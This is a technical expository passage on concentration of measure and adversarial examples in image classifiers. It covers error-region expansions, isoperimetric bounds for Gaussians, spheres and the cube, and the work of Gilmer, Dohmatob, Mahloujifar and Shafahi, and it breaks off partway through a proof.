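# Concentration of measure in image datasets and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

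## Error regions, their expansions and the concentration function

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier here is any function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. In practice it is usually a trained neural network. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces the surge of interest in adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues, who published pairs of images that a person could not tell apart but that neural networks labelled differently. Many proposed defences followed, but stronger attacks broke most of them, and some researchers began to ask whether a robust classifier exists.

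One argument that adversarial examples are inevitable rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost everything else. If a classifier erred on 1% of inputs in such a space, nearly every input would be close to a mistake. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) makes this argument for every classifier with a noticeable error rate, regardless of how it was trained, provided that the inputs follow a concentrated distribution. Whether photographs and handwritten digits do is an empirical question. To test it, researchers first had to define "close to a mistake" as a quantity they could estimate from data.

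### Images, norms and budgets

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of such images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Researchers usually scale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1. They treat the images as random draws from a probability distribution μ on this space, and nobody knows μ exactly.

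The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make in the chosen norm. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An attacker may therefore change every MNIST pixel by up to almost a third of the range from black to white, and every CIFAR-10 colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps.

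A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Zhang and Evans (2021) use on the same images in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. However, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single coordinate by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow. To compare the two norms, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, multiply the ℓ∞ budget by √(n/π), where n is the number of dimensions. This rule is meant to give the two sets of allowed changes roughly equal volume. It converts 8/255 on CIFAR-10 into an ℓ2 budget of 0.981, and 0.3 on MNIST into 4.74. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), cautions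 that neither norm perfectly models human perception. Both are useful because they define mathematically which changes the attacker can make.

### From mistakes to a property of the data

Let c be the ground truth, the function that gives each input its correct label, and let f be a classifier. The error region E is the set of inputs on which the two disagree:

E = { x : f(x) ≠ c(x) }.

The risk of f is μ(E), the probability that an unperturbed input falls in the error region E. For any set A, the ε-expansion A(ε) is the set of all points within distance ε of A. The adversarial risk of f is the probability that a random input x lies within distance ε of some x′ for which f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

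These definitions fit together directly. An input x has a wrongly classified point within reach exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x, which is to say when x belongs to E(ε). Therefore

adversarial risk of f at budget ε = μ(E(ε)),

and with ε = 0 the formula gives back the ordinary risk. Mahloujifar and colleagues write this identity into their 2018 definition, along with a technical condition that expansions must be sets to which μ assigns a probability. Its use is that the classifier's architecture and training drop out of the problem. All that matters is how much probability the error region holds, and how much more it takes in when it grows by ε in every direction.

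Some sets grow less than others, and the concentration function records the least growth possible:

h(μ, α, ε) = the infimum of μ(A(ε)) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α.

The infimum is the smallest value, or the limit of ever smaller values if no set attains it. Mathematicians traditionally fix α at 1/2 and study one minus this quantity, which is the share of probability left outside the expansion. For classifiers, α has to be much smaller because it represents an error rate.

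The bound on adversarial risk now takes two lines:

1. The error region has μ(E) = Risk(f), so it is one of the sets that compete in the definition of h(μ, Risk(f), ε).
2. Hence adversarial risk = μ(E(ε)) ≥ h(μ, Risk(f), ε).

No classifier can have adversarial risk below h evaluated at its own error rate. This bound is tight when there are at least two labels, because any set A is then the error region of some classifier, one that agrees with the ground truth outside A and returns a wrong label everywhere inside it. Finding the set of measure at least α with the smallest expansion is therefore the same problem as finding the most robust classifier with risk at least α.

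That best value, 1 − h(μ, α, ε), is the intrinsic robustness limit, the highest robustness (one minus adversarial risk) that any classifier with risk at least α could have. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, point out that the limit depends only on the input distribution, the allowed perturbations and α, and not on the class of models being trained. Constructing the classifier from A requires complete knowledge of the ground truth, so although such a classifier exists, a learning algorithm may never find it.

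The threshold α must be above zero, because with α = 0 the empty set qualifies, its expansion is also empty, and the limit is a useless 100%. In their 2019 experiments, Mahloujifar and colleagues chose α to match the error rates of the best classifiers of the time, 0.01 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Evans stress that h does not depend on labels. Reassigning every image in CIFAR-10 to a different class would leave h unchanged.

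The value of h lies between α and 1. When h is near 1, almost every input is within the perturbation budget of an error, so no imperfect classifier can be robust, whereas concentration barely limits robustness when h is near α. For high-dimensional spheres and Gaussian distributions, h approaches 1 at small budgets, but estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are much lower.

### A worked example on a line

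Suppose inputs are single numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability of a set is its length. A classifier has risk 0.05 and the budget is 0.02. The error region could be one interval from 0 to 0.05; one interval from 0.475 to 0.525; or ten intervals of length 0.005, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

| Error region | Risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.02 | Robustness | Average distance to an error |
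|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval at the end | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.451 |
| One interval in the middle | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.226 |
| Ten separate pieces | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.023 |

The interval at the end can grow on only one side, so it gains 0.02. The interval in the middle grows by 0.02 on each side, for a total of 0.04. Each of the ten pieces also gains 0.04, and since the expanded pieces do not overlap, the gains add up to 0.4. With 24 evenly spaced pieces, the expansion covers the whole line, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time would have no robustness to perturbations of 0.02.

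No set of measure at least 0.05 has a smaller expansion than the interval at the end. If a set's expansion misses some point, then on the path from the nearest part of the set to that point, the first stretch of length 0.02 is in the expansion but not in the set, so expansion adds at least 0.02 to the measure. Hence h(μ, 0.05, 0.02) = 0.07 and the intrinsic robustness limit is 93%. The classifier whose error region has ten pieces falls 38 percentage points short of that limit, entirely because of the shape of that region and not because of concentration.

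The last column of the table matters for reading the literature because Diochnos and colleagues use "robustness" for the average distance from an input to the error region, while the limit above is a probability at a fixed budget. A classifier can have a large average distance and still have many inputs whose distance to the error region is within the budget.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

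So far we have compared the classifier's output on the perturbed input, f(x′), with that input's true label, c(x′). Much of the literature makes a different comparison. Diochnos and colleagues sort definitions of adversarial examples by what f(x′) must differ from. The error-region definition requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), the prediction-change definition requires f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the corrupted-instance definition requires f(x′) ≠ c(x), where x is the original input.

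The line from 0 to 1 is enough to pull them apart. Let the true class be A below 0.5 and B above, so that the two classes touch. One classifier equals the ground truth. A second switches from A to B at 0.55, which gives it a risk of 0.05. At a budget of 0.02 the three definitions produce these adversarial risks:

| Definition | f(x′) must differ from | Classifier equal to the ground truth | Classifier that switches at 0.55 |
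|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | c(x′) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Prediction change | f(x) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Corrupted instance | c(x) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The input 0.49 shows why the second classifier gets different scores. Its true class is A, and the classifier returns A. Moving the input to 0.505 changes its true class to B, but the classifier still returns A. This is a successful attack under the error-region definition but not under the other two, because the output has not changed and still matches the original label.

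The column for the perfect classifier matters more for the theorems. A classifier equal to the ground truth has an empty error region. The expansion of an empty set is empty, so the classifier's adversarial risk is zero at every budget. This holds even where two true classes touch, because an arbitrarily small step across the border changes both the correct answer and the classifier's output. Under the other two definitions, every input within ε of the border counts toward the same classifier's adversarial risk.

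*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), a theoretical paper, gives an extreme example of this. It considers functions that label a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so under the corrupted-instance definition the ground truth itself has an adversarial risk of 1 at a budget of one bit. The paper therefore adopts the error-region definition.

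The definitions can also overstate robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1" on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the true rule uses 5 bits and a learned rule uses the same 5 plus 35 irrelevant ones. The learned rule is wrong on about 3% of inputs. By their formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip 20 bits on average to alter its output. By the error-region definition, the attacker never needs more than six flips. Turning on the five relevant bits makes the correct answer yes, while the learned rule almost always still answers no. If the irrelevant bits all happen to be on, a sixth flip turns one off. They found this pattern in practice with FIND-S, a classic algorithm that starts from the most restrictive rule and drops conditions as examples contradict them.

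The error-region, corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that no change within the budget alters the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). This alone makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. The second is that the classifier is right on the original input, so f(x) = c(x). With both, all three definitions are equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) judge in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both assumptions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the three definitions are nearly equivalent. That is plausible for a sharp photograph of a truck at 8/255, but less obvious for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 when every pixel may move by 0.3.

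Experimenters mostly use the corrupted-instance definition because it needs only the label of each original image, which a test set supplies. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes it as the most widely used in the literature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* uses a definition of this type. The error-region definition needs the correct label of every point within the budget, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) observes that this label may be unknown. The error-region definition also needs every input to have one definite correct label, and Prescott and colleagues note that it does not apply where labels are partly random.

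This mismatch affects every comparison between theory and practice. The limit 1 − h uses the error-region definition, while robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, uses the corrupted-instance definition. Comparing them relies on the assumption of truth proximity. If that assumption fails, the comparison could be wrong in either direction, since the error-region figure in the table above is lower than the corrupted-instance figure for one classifier and higher for the other.

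*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) measures how much the distinction matters when the true boundary between two classes and the classifier's boundary are both flat. In the paper, an attack is consistent if it flips the classifier's output without changing the true score, which determines the correct label. Such an attack has to move the input parallel to the true boundary, so it can succeed only if the classifier's boundary is tilted relative to the true one. For a standard Gaussian distribution and an ℓ2 budget ε, the paper's formula for the probability that a consistent attack exists reduces to 2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1, where θ is the angle between the two boundaries and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With ε = 1 and θ = 30 degrees, this probability is 38%. With the same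 budget, an attacker who may also change the true label can flip the output for 68% of inputs. That figure is still 68% when θ is zero and the classifier is perfect, but the probability of a consistent attack is then zero.

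## The argument from a non-zero error rate

The argument that every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier errs on a share α of unperturbed inputs, and α is above zero.
2. The inputs follow a concentrated distribution, so expanding any set of probability α by some distance ε makes it cover almost everything.
3. That ε is small beside the typical distance between two inputs.
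4. Therefore almost every input has an adversarial example that differs from it by a comparatively small amount.

The conclusion follows from the premises because adversarial risk is the probability of the expanded error region, so any dispute has to be about the premises. For Gaussian distributions and spheres, mathematicians have proved that the data are concentrated and that the required ε is comparatively small.

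### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

In a standard Gaussian distribution on n dimensions, the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set of a given size grows when it is expanded by a given distance. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved the Gaussian version in 1974, and Borell in 1975. As Prescott and colleagues state it, if a set A and a half-space H have the same probability, then A expanded by ε in the ℓ2 norm has at least as much probability as H expanded by ε.

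A half-space consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, such as all points whose first coordinate is at most t. This half-space has probability Φ(t), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Expanding it by ε moves the boundary to t + ε and raises its probability to Φ(t + ε). Choosing t so that Φ(t) = α gives the concentration function exactly:

h(μ, α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

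For α = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33, so the boundary starts 2.33 from the centre. An expansion of 2.33 moves the boundary to the centre, so the expanded set contains half of all points. An expansion of 4.65 raises this to 99%. Any classifier with an error rate of 1% on this distribution therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 50% at a budget of 2.33 and at least 99% at 4.65.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but dimension matters because typical distances grow with it while the required budget stays the same. On a line, almost all points lie within 2.33 of the centre. In 784 dimensions, the dimension of an MNIST image, a typical point has norm √784 = 28, so 2.33 is 8% of the norm, and two random points are about 40 apart. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. A Gaussian distribution of that dimension has a typical norm of 388, and 2.33 is 0.6%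 of that.

Half-spaces grow slowest because they have the least boundary for their probability. When a set expands by a tiny distance, its probability increases by that distance times the probability density integrated over its boundary. The table compares three sets, each with probability 0.01, in 784 dimensions.

| Error region | Initial gain per unit of ε | ε that reaches half of all points | ε that reaches 99% |
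|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 0.027 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides | 0.029 | 1.90 | 2.56 |
| Ball around the centre | 0.038 | 1.63 | 3.29 |

The ball's probability grows quickly as it expands because 98% of the points lie between 26.4 and 29.6 from the centre. A ball with probability 0.01 has a radius of 26.4, so its whole surface borders that thin shell, whereas the flat boundary of a half-space crosses the shell in only one place. The error region of a trained network is usually more complicated than any of these sets, and the inequality guarantees that its probability grows at least as much as that of a half-space with the same initial probability when both are expanded by the same distance.

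### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as "Adversarial Spheres"), tested the argument on a problem whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere the point came from. It can classify every point correctly by comparing the point's norm with a threshold such as 1.15. Moving a point along its own sphere never changes the correct label, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree for attacks of this kind.

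Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss. After each step they moved the point back onto its sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors at the end of training, but in 100 dimensions it found them about 0.7 away.

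"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier errs on a share α of the inner sphere, with α at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n. For a constant error rate this is O(1/√n), meaning at most a fixed multiple of 1/√n. The proof uses an older isoperimetric inequality for spheres. Among sets of a given size, the one with the greatest average distance from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

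In 500 dimensions, a cap holding only 1% of the unit sphere stretches from the pole almost to the equator. A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so the cap contains every point whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. This coordinate is 1 at the pole and 0 at the equator, so the cap stops 6 degrees short of the equator. Most points lie close to the equator, at an average distance of about 0.104 from the cap. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap holding 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and the average point is nearly 80 degrees from the cap.

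A theorem about the best possible error region may not describe the error regions of actual networks. To test whether it does, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, ranging from a single hidden layer to eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million samples and its average distance to an error from 100 attacked points. All the networks came close to the bound. Some appeared to do slightly better than it allows, which is possible because the attack does not always find the nearest error. On this dataset, then, the error rate accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability, and the shape of the error region contributes little, unlike in the earlier example on the line.

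By the same formula, doubling robustness on the spheres, from an average distance of 0.104 to 0.208, requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of roughly 6,000.

The theorem explains less about the very accurate network, which made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere. Its error rate there is therefore probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound allows an average distance to the nearest error of up to 0.22, and at lower rates it allows more. The measured average was 0.18, so the theorem alone does not explain why this network's errors were so close.

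### Lévy families

The proofs for spheres and Gaussians both use the exact shape of the slowest-growing set. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument does not need this shape. They start from the traditional concentration function T(b). If a set with probability at least one half is expanded to include every point within distance b, T(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside it. Their proof takes an error region E with error rate α and expands it twice.

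The first expansion uses a distance b₁ with T(b₁) < α, which ensures that E(b₁) holds more than half of the probability. If it held half or less, the set S of all points outside E(b₁) would hold at least half, and expanding S by b₁ would leave out less than α. Since E has probability α, the expanded S would overlap E, so some point of S would lie within b₁ of E. This is impossible because every point of S is further than b₁ from E. A second expansion by b₂ then leaves out at most T(b₂), so the adversarial risk at a total budget of b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − T(b₂).

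To put numbers on b₁ and b₂, Mahloujifar and colleagues use normal Lévy families. These are sequences of distributions, one for each dimension n, for which

T(b) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂ b² n)

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. Examples include the unit sphere, the Gaussian distribution rescaled to typical length 1, the unit cube with distances rescaled so that its diameter is 1, random permutations and any list of n independent draws. For a normal Lévy family, an adversarial risk of 1 − γ requires a budget of at most about

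(√ln(k₁/α) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂ n).

The printed theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, which gives a smaller budget than its proof supports. The dependence on n is the same either way.

For black-and-white images of n pixels, each drawn independently, an inequality by Talagrand, which Mahloujifar and colleagues quote, implies that the images more than b pixels away from a set of probability α have total probability at most exp(−b²/n)/α. With n = 784 and α = 0.01, an attacker who can change 65 pixels can reach the set from at least half of all images, and one who can change 85 can reach it from at least 99%. If black and white are equally likely, two random images differ in 392 pixels on average.

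The paper's abstract gives the distance to adversarial examples as O(√n), while its theorem gives it as O(1/√n). The two statements use different distance scales, as the table shows.

| Distribution and distance | Typical distance between two inputs | Budget that reaches most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, ℓ2 | 1.4 | proportional to 1/√n |
| Standard Gaussian, ℓ2 | √(2n) | constant |
| n random bits, number of flips | n/2 | proportional to √n |

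In each row, the budget divided by the typical distance shrinks like 1/√n. The argument depends on this ratio, which is the same on every scale.

Rotations of d-dimensional space also form a normal Lévy family. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that several kinds of random convolutional network have adversarial examples, at any constant depth and any width. The result does not carry over to trained networks.

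### Dohmatob's transport-cost condition

All the results so far treat the inputs as one distribution. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, instead places a condition on each class separately, and his condition covers many more distributions than the sphere and the Gaussian. It compares two ways of measuring how far a distribution ν is from μ. One is the transport cost W₂(ν, μ), the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel under the cheapest plan for turning μ into ν. The other is the relative entropy KL(ν‖μ), which measures how strongly ν differs from μ in the probabilities it assigns, without regard to distance. The distribution μ satisfies the condition T₂(c) if

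W₂(ν, μ) ≤ √(2c · KL(ν‖μ)) for every ν that gives probability only where μ does.

Concentration follows from this condition in a few steps. Let B be a set of inputs on which the classifier errs.

1. Restrict μ to B. The relative entropy of the restricted distribution is ln(1/μ(B)), so its transport cost from μ is at most √(2c ln(1/μ(B))).
2. Restrict μ to the points outside B(ε). By the same reasoning, the transport cost is at most √(2c ln(1/(1 − μ(B(ε))))).
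3. Every point of B is at least ε away from every point outside B(ε), so turning one restricted distribution into the other costs at least ε.
4. Going from one to the other by way of μ cannot be cheaper than going directly, so the two upper bounds add up to at least ε.

If ε is much larger than the bound in step 1, the bound in step 2 must also be large. That is possible only if very little probability lies outside B(ε).

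If a class satisfies T₂(σ²) and the classifier errs on it with probability α, the resulting theorem gives a critical budget of σ√(2 ln(1/α)). At any budget ε above this, the classifier's robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − critical budget)²/(2σ²)). Dohmatob describes σ as the natural noise level of the class. In the Gaussian case with σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the critical budget is 3.03, and the theorem guarantees that an attacker can cause errors on half of the class at a budget of 4.21 and on 99% of it at 6.07. The exact Gaussian values are 2.33 and 4.65, so the general bound is not tight in this case.

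The condition holds for Gaussian distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. More generally, it holds for densities whose logarithm curves downwards at least as strongly as that of such a Gaussian. It also holds for the uniform distribution on curved surfaces such as spheres, and for smooth transformations of any distribution that satisfies it, including the generative models covered in a later section. For the unit sphere, σ is about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions with an error rate of 1%, Dohmatob's method gives an average distance to the nearest error of at most 0.19. This bound depends on n in the same way as the result of Gilmer and colleagues, but it is nearly twice the 0.104 that the cap gives.

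### Classifiers with few or no errors

None of these theorems restricts a classifier with zero risk, because such a classifier has an empty error region. Dohmatob's critical budget, for example, becomes infinite at α = 0. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this a limitation of the whole approach. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube also covers perfect classifiers, but it uses a different definition of adversarial examples and a different condition on the data.

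Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can sometimes produce a perfect classifier. They built a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid has 500 coefficients, one per dimension, and the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if all of them lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, every coefficient was in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

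With a training set of one million points, at least 325 of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the range, but it made no errors on 20 million test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out for a typical point, so the sum falls on the correct side of the boundary, but an attacker can choose a point for which they do not average out. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose coefficients all started out correct. Adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss, which does not directly track the number of errors. So even when the architecture permits zero risk, ordinary training can move the network away from it.

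A classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 test images may still have an error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that error rate, half of all inputs in the Gaussian case lie within 3.43 of an error, compared with 2.33 at an error rate of 1%.

How much the bound weakens as α falls depends on whether one holds the budget fixed or asks what budget an attacker needs. These are the figures for a standard Gaussian:

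| Error rate α | ε that reaches half of all points | ε that reaches 99% | Share of points reached at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 4.65 | 9.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 6.05 | 0.33% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 7.08 | 0.009% |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 9.36 | 0.00000008% |

The budget needed to reach an error from half of all points only triples while the error rate falls by a factor of ten billion, and it remains modest compared with a typical norm of 28. Keeping half of the points more than 28 away from every error would require an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁷². Mahloujifar and colleagues state more generally that, in a normal Lévy family, the budget becomes negligible relative to typical distances as n grows, unless the error rate shrinks exponentially with n.

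At a fixed budget of 1, however, the guaranteed adversarial risk falls almost as fast as the error rate itself. A defender who cares about one specific budget can therefore make the guaranteed risk small by making the classifier more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues similarly conclude that the way to reduce adversarial examples on the spheres is to reduce ordinary errors. The first row of the table is the relevant one for image classifiers with error rates of 1% or 5%, and the bound there would be strong if images were Gaussian.

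### The size of the perturbation depends on the norm

The premise that ε is comparatively small holds for the ℓ2 norm in all the examples above, but it fails for the ℓ∞ norm on a standard Gaussian. Prescott and colleagues proved that the concentration function for that norm is again Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), and that the slowest-growing set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis. A budget of 2.33 then allows the attacker to move every coordinate by 2.33 standard deviations, which is enough to replace most of the image.

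If a classifier's errors depend on a single coordinate, an attacker gains nothing from being able to change the other 783. If the errors depend equally on all coordinates, the attacker can spread the change over all of them, and an ℓ∞ budget of 2.33/28 = 0.083 is enough to move half of the points into the error region. Concentration does not make this second kind of vulnerability inevitable, because a classifier with the first kind of error region exists.

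A corollary in Dohmatob's paper contradicts this by stating that an ℓ∞ budget of order σ/√n suffices against every imperfect classifier. The proof assumes that every point within ℓ2 distance ε√n of the error region is also within ℓ∞ distance ε of it, but only the converse is true. One counterexample is a standard Gaussian class in 784 dimensions with a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate is below −2.33. The classifier's robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.217 is 98%, because a shift of that size in the first coordinate pushes few additional points below −2.33. The corollary implies that it is at most 1%. The main theorem does not depend on the faulty step in the proof.

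At the perturbation budgets used in experiments, the Gaussian bound depends heavily on the norm. If the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier with a 5% error rate would have an adversarial risk of at least 64% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the guaranteed minimum would be only 6.4%. So even for images of pure noise, the Gaussian argument guarantees little risk beyond the error rate from the ℓ∞ attacks that much of the experimental literature studies.

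### Whether images are concentrated

Real images are not independent noise, and these proofs do not show that they are concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question to future work. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most formal derivations rest on simple synthetic distributions, such as uniform distributions and mixtures of Gaussians, whose assumptions are unrealistic for real datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) still describe the concentration premise as largely unverified in practice.

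The premise is also open to doubt for any dataset with several distinct classes, because the theorems apply to every set of sufficient probability, and a true class is such a set. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, one of which is trucks, and truth proximity holds, so that no change within the budget alters the true label. Every image within ε of a truck is then also a truck, so expanding the set of all trucks by ε adds nothing to it, and its probability stays at 0.1. Hence h(μ, α, ε) is at most 0.1 for every α up to 0.1, and the intrinsic robustness limit is at least 90%.

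The whole distribution of images cannot be strongly concentrated at a budget that leaves all true labels unchanged. If it were, almost every photograph of a dog would lie within that budget of a real photograph of a truck. The classifier that attains the 90% is useless in practice, because all its errors are in one class and it may misclassify that entire class.

Dohmatob's theorem avoids this objection because it requires concentration only within each class. If every class were concentrated and the classifier erred on 1% of each, almost all inputs would be vulnerable, even with wide gaps between the classes. The concentric spheres have this structure. The argument would therefore explain the vulnerability of image classifiers only if the images within each class, such as photographs of trucks, were concentrated.

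Dohmatob trained a convolutional network to 98% accuracy on MNIST and attacked it with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Its accuracy fell slowly, then sharply, until it reached chance level, which resembles the pattern his theorem predicts. He takes this as a sign that the theorem may apply more widely than he could prove, but adds that a more extensive study would be needed. The evidence is weak because the experiment tested only one network, and a network with a badly placed decision boundary could produce the same curve on data that are not concentrated.

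Gilmer and colleagues looked for an error region on MNIST that is far from most digits. They took the direction in which the training images vary most and placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the images fell on one side. The resulting half-space also held 1% of the test images, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3 to its nearest error, about a fifth of what the half-space achieved. Networks trained on the spheres, by contrast, came close to the theoretical optimum. The MNIST network's error rate therefore cannot account for its vulnerability as it could on the spheres.

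## The argument from spread-out classes on the cube

The theorems of the previous section start from the error region, so they place no restriction on a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, start instead from all the inputs that the classifier labels as something other than a given class. Every classifier that uses at least two labels has such a region, however accurate it is. The inputs fill the unit cube [0,1]ⁿ, which suits images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. To cover accurate classifiers, the theorem has to assume that each class is spread thinly over the cube.

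### An isoperimetric inequality for the cube

For spheres and Gaussian distributions, mathematicians know which set grows slowest. On the cube, the slowest-growing shape depends on its volume and on ε. Two ways of halving the cube show the dependence on ε. One half contains all points whose first coordinate is at most 1/2, and the other, cut across the main diagonal, contains all points whose coordinates add up to at most n/2. In high dimensions and in the ℓ2 norm, an expansion by 0.1 takes the first half to 60% of the cube and the second to about 64%. An expansion by 0.5 takes the first half to 100% and the second only to about 96%.

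Shafahi and colleagues avoid the question of shape by borrowing the inequality for Gaussian distributions:

1. Take a standard Gaussian vector and apply Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, to each coordinate. The result is uniformly distributed over the cube.
2. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The map therefore shortens every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.51.
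3. Let A be a set in the cube with volume Φ(a). The Gaussian vectors that land in A have probability Φ(a). By the Gaussian inequality, expanding this set of vectors by √(2π)ε raises its probability to at least Φ(a + √(2π)ε).
4. Because the map shortens distances, every vector in the expanded set lands within ε of A.

Hence

vol(A(ε)) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)ε).

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. The same bound holds for the ℓ∞ norm, because a change of ℓ2 length ε moves no coordinate by more than ε.

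If A fills at least half the cube, then a is at least 0, and the volume left outside A(ε) is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). A standard estimate of the normal tail simplifies this. For z > 0, 1 − Φ(z) is less than exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). With z = √(2π)ε, the exponent z²/2 equals πε² and the denominator equals 2πε, so

volume outside A(ε) ≤ exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The paper prints the exponent as −2πε², both here and in its theorem for the cube. The error comes from the last line of the proof, where the tail estimate has exp(−t²) instead of exp(−t²/2). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted it in 2026 and use −πε². The printed inequality is false because its bound is too small. In the limit of many dimensions, the volume at a distance of more than 2 from the half of the cube below the diagonal cut is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹², but the printed formula allows less than 1.0 × 10⁻¹².

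### The theorem and its proof

Let class c have probability density ρ_c on the cube, and let U_c be the maximum of ρ_c. The cube has volume 1, so uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, and U_c is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of uniform noise. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example.

Suppose the classifier gives the label c to at most half the cube. The theorem then states that, with probability at least

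1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random input from class c is one that the classifier gets wrong or one that has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. The proof has four steps:

1. The region with labels other than c fills at least half the cube.
2. By the inequality above, its ε-expansion covers all of the cube except a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. An input from class c is safe only if the classifier gives c to it and to everything within ε of it. All safe inputs therefore lie in that leftover volume.
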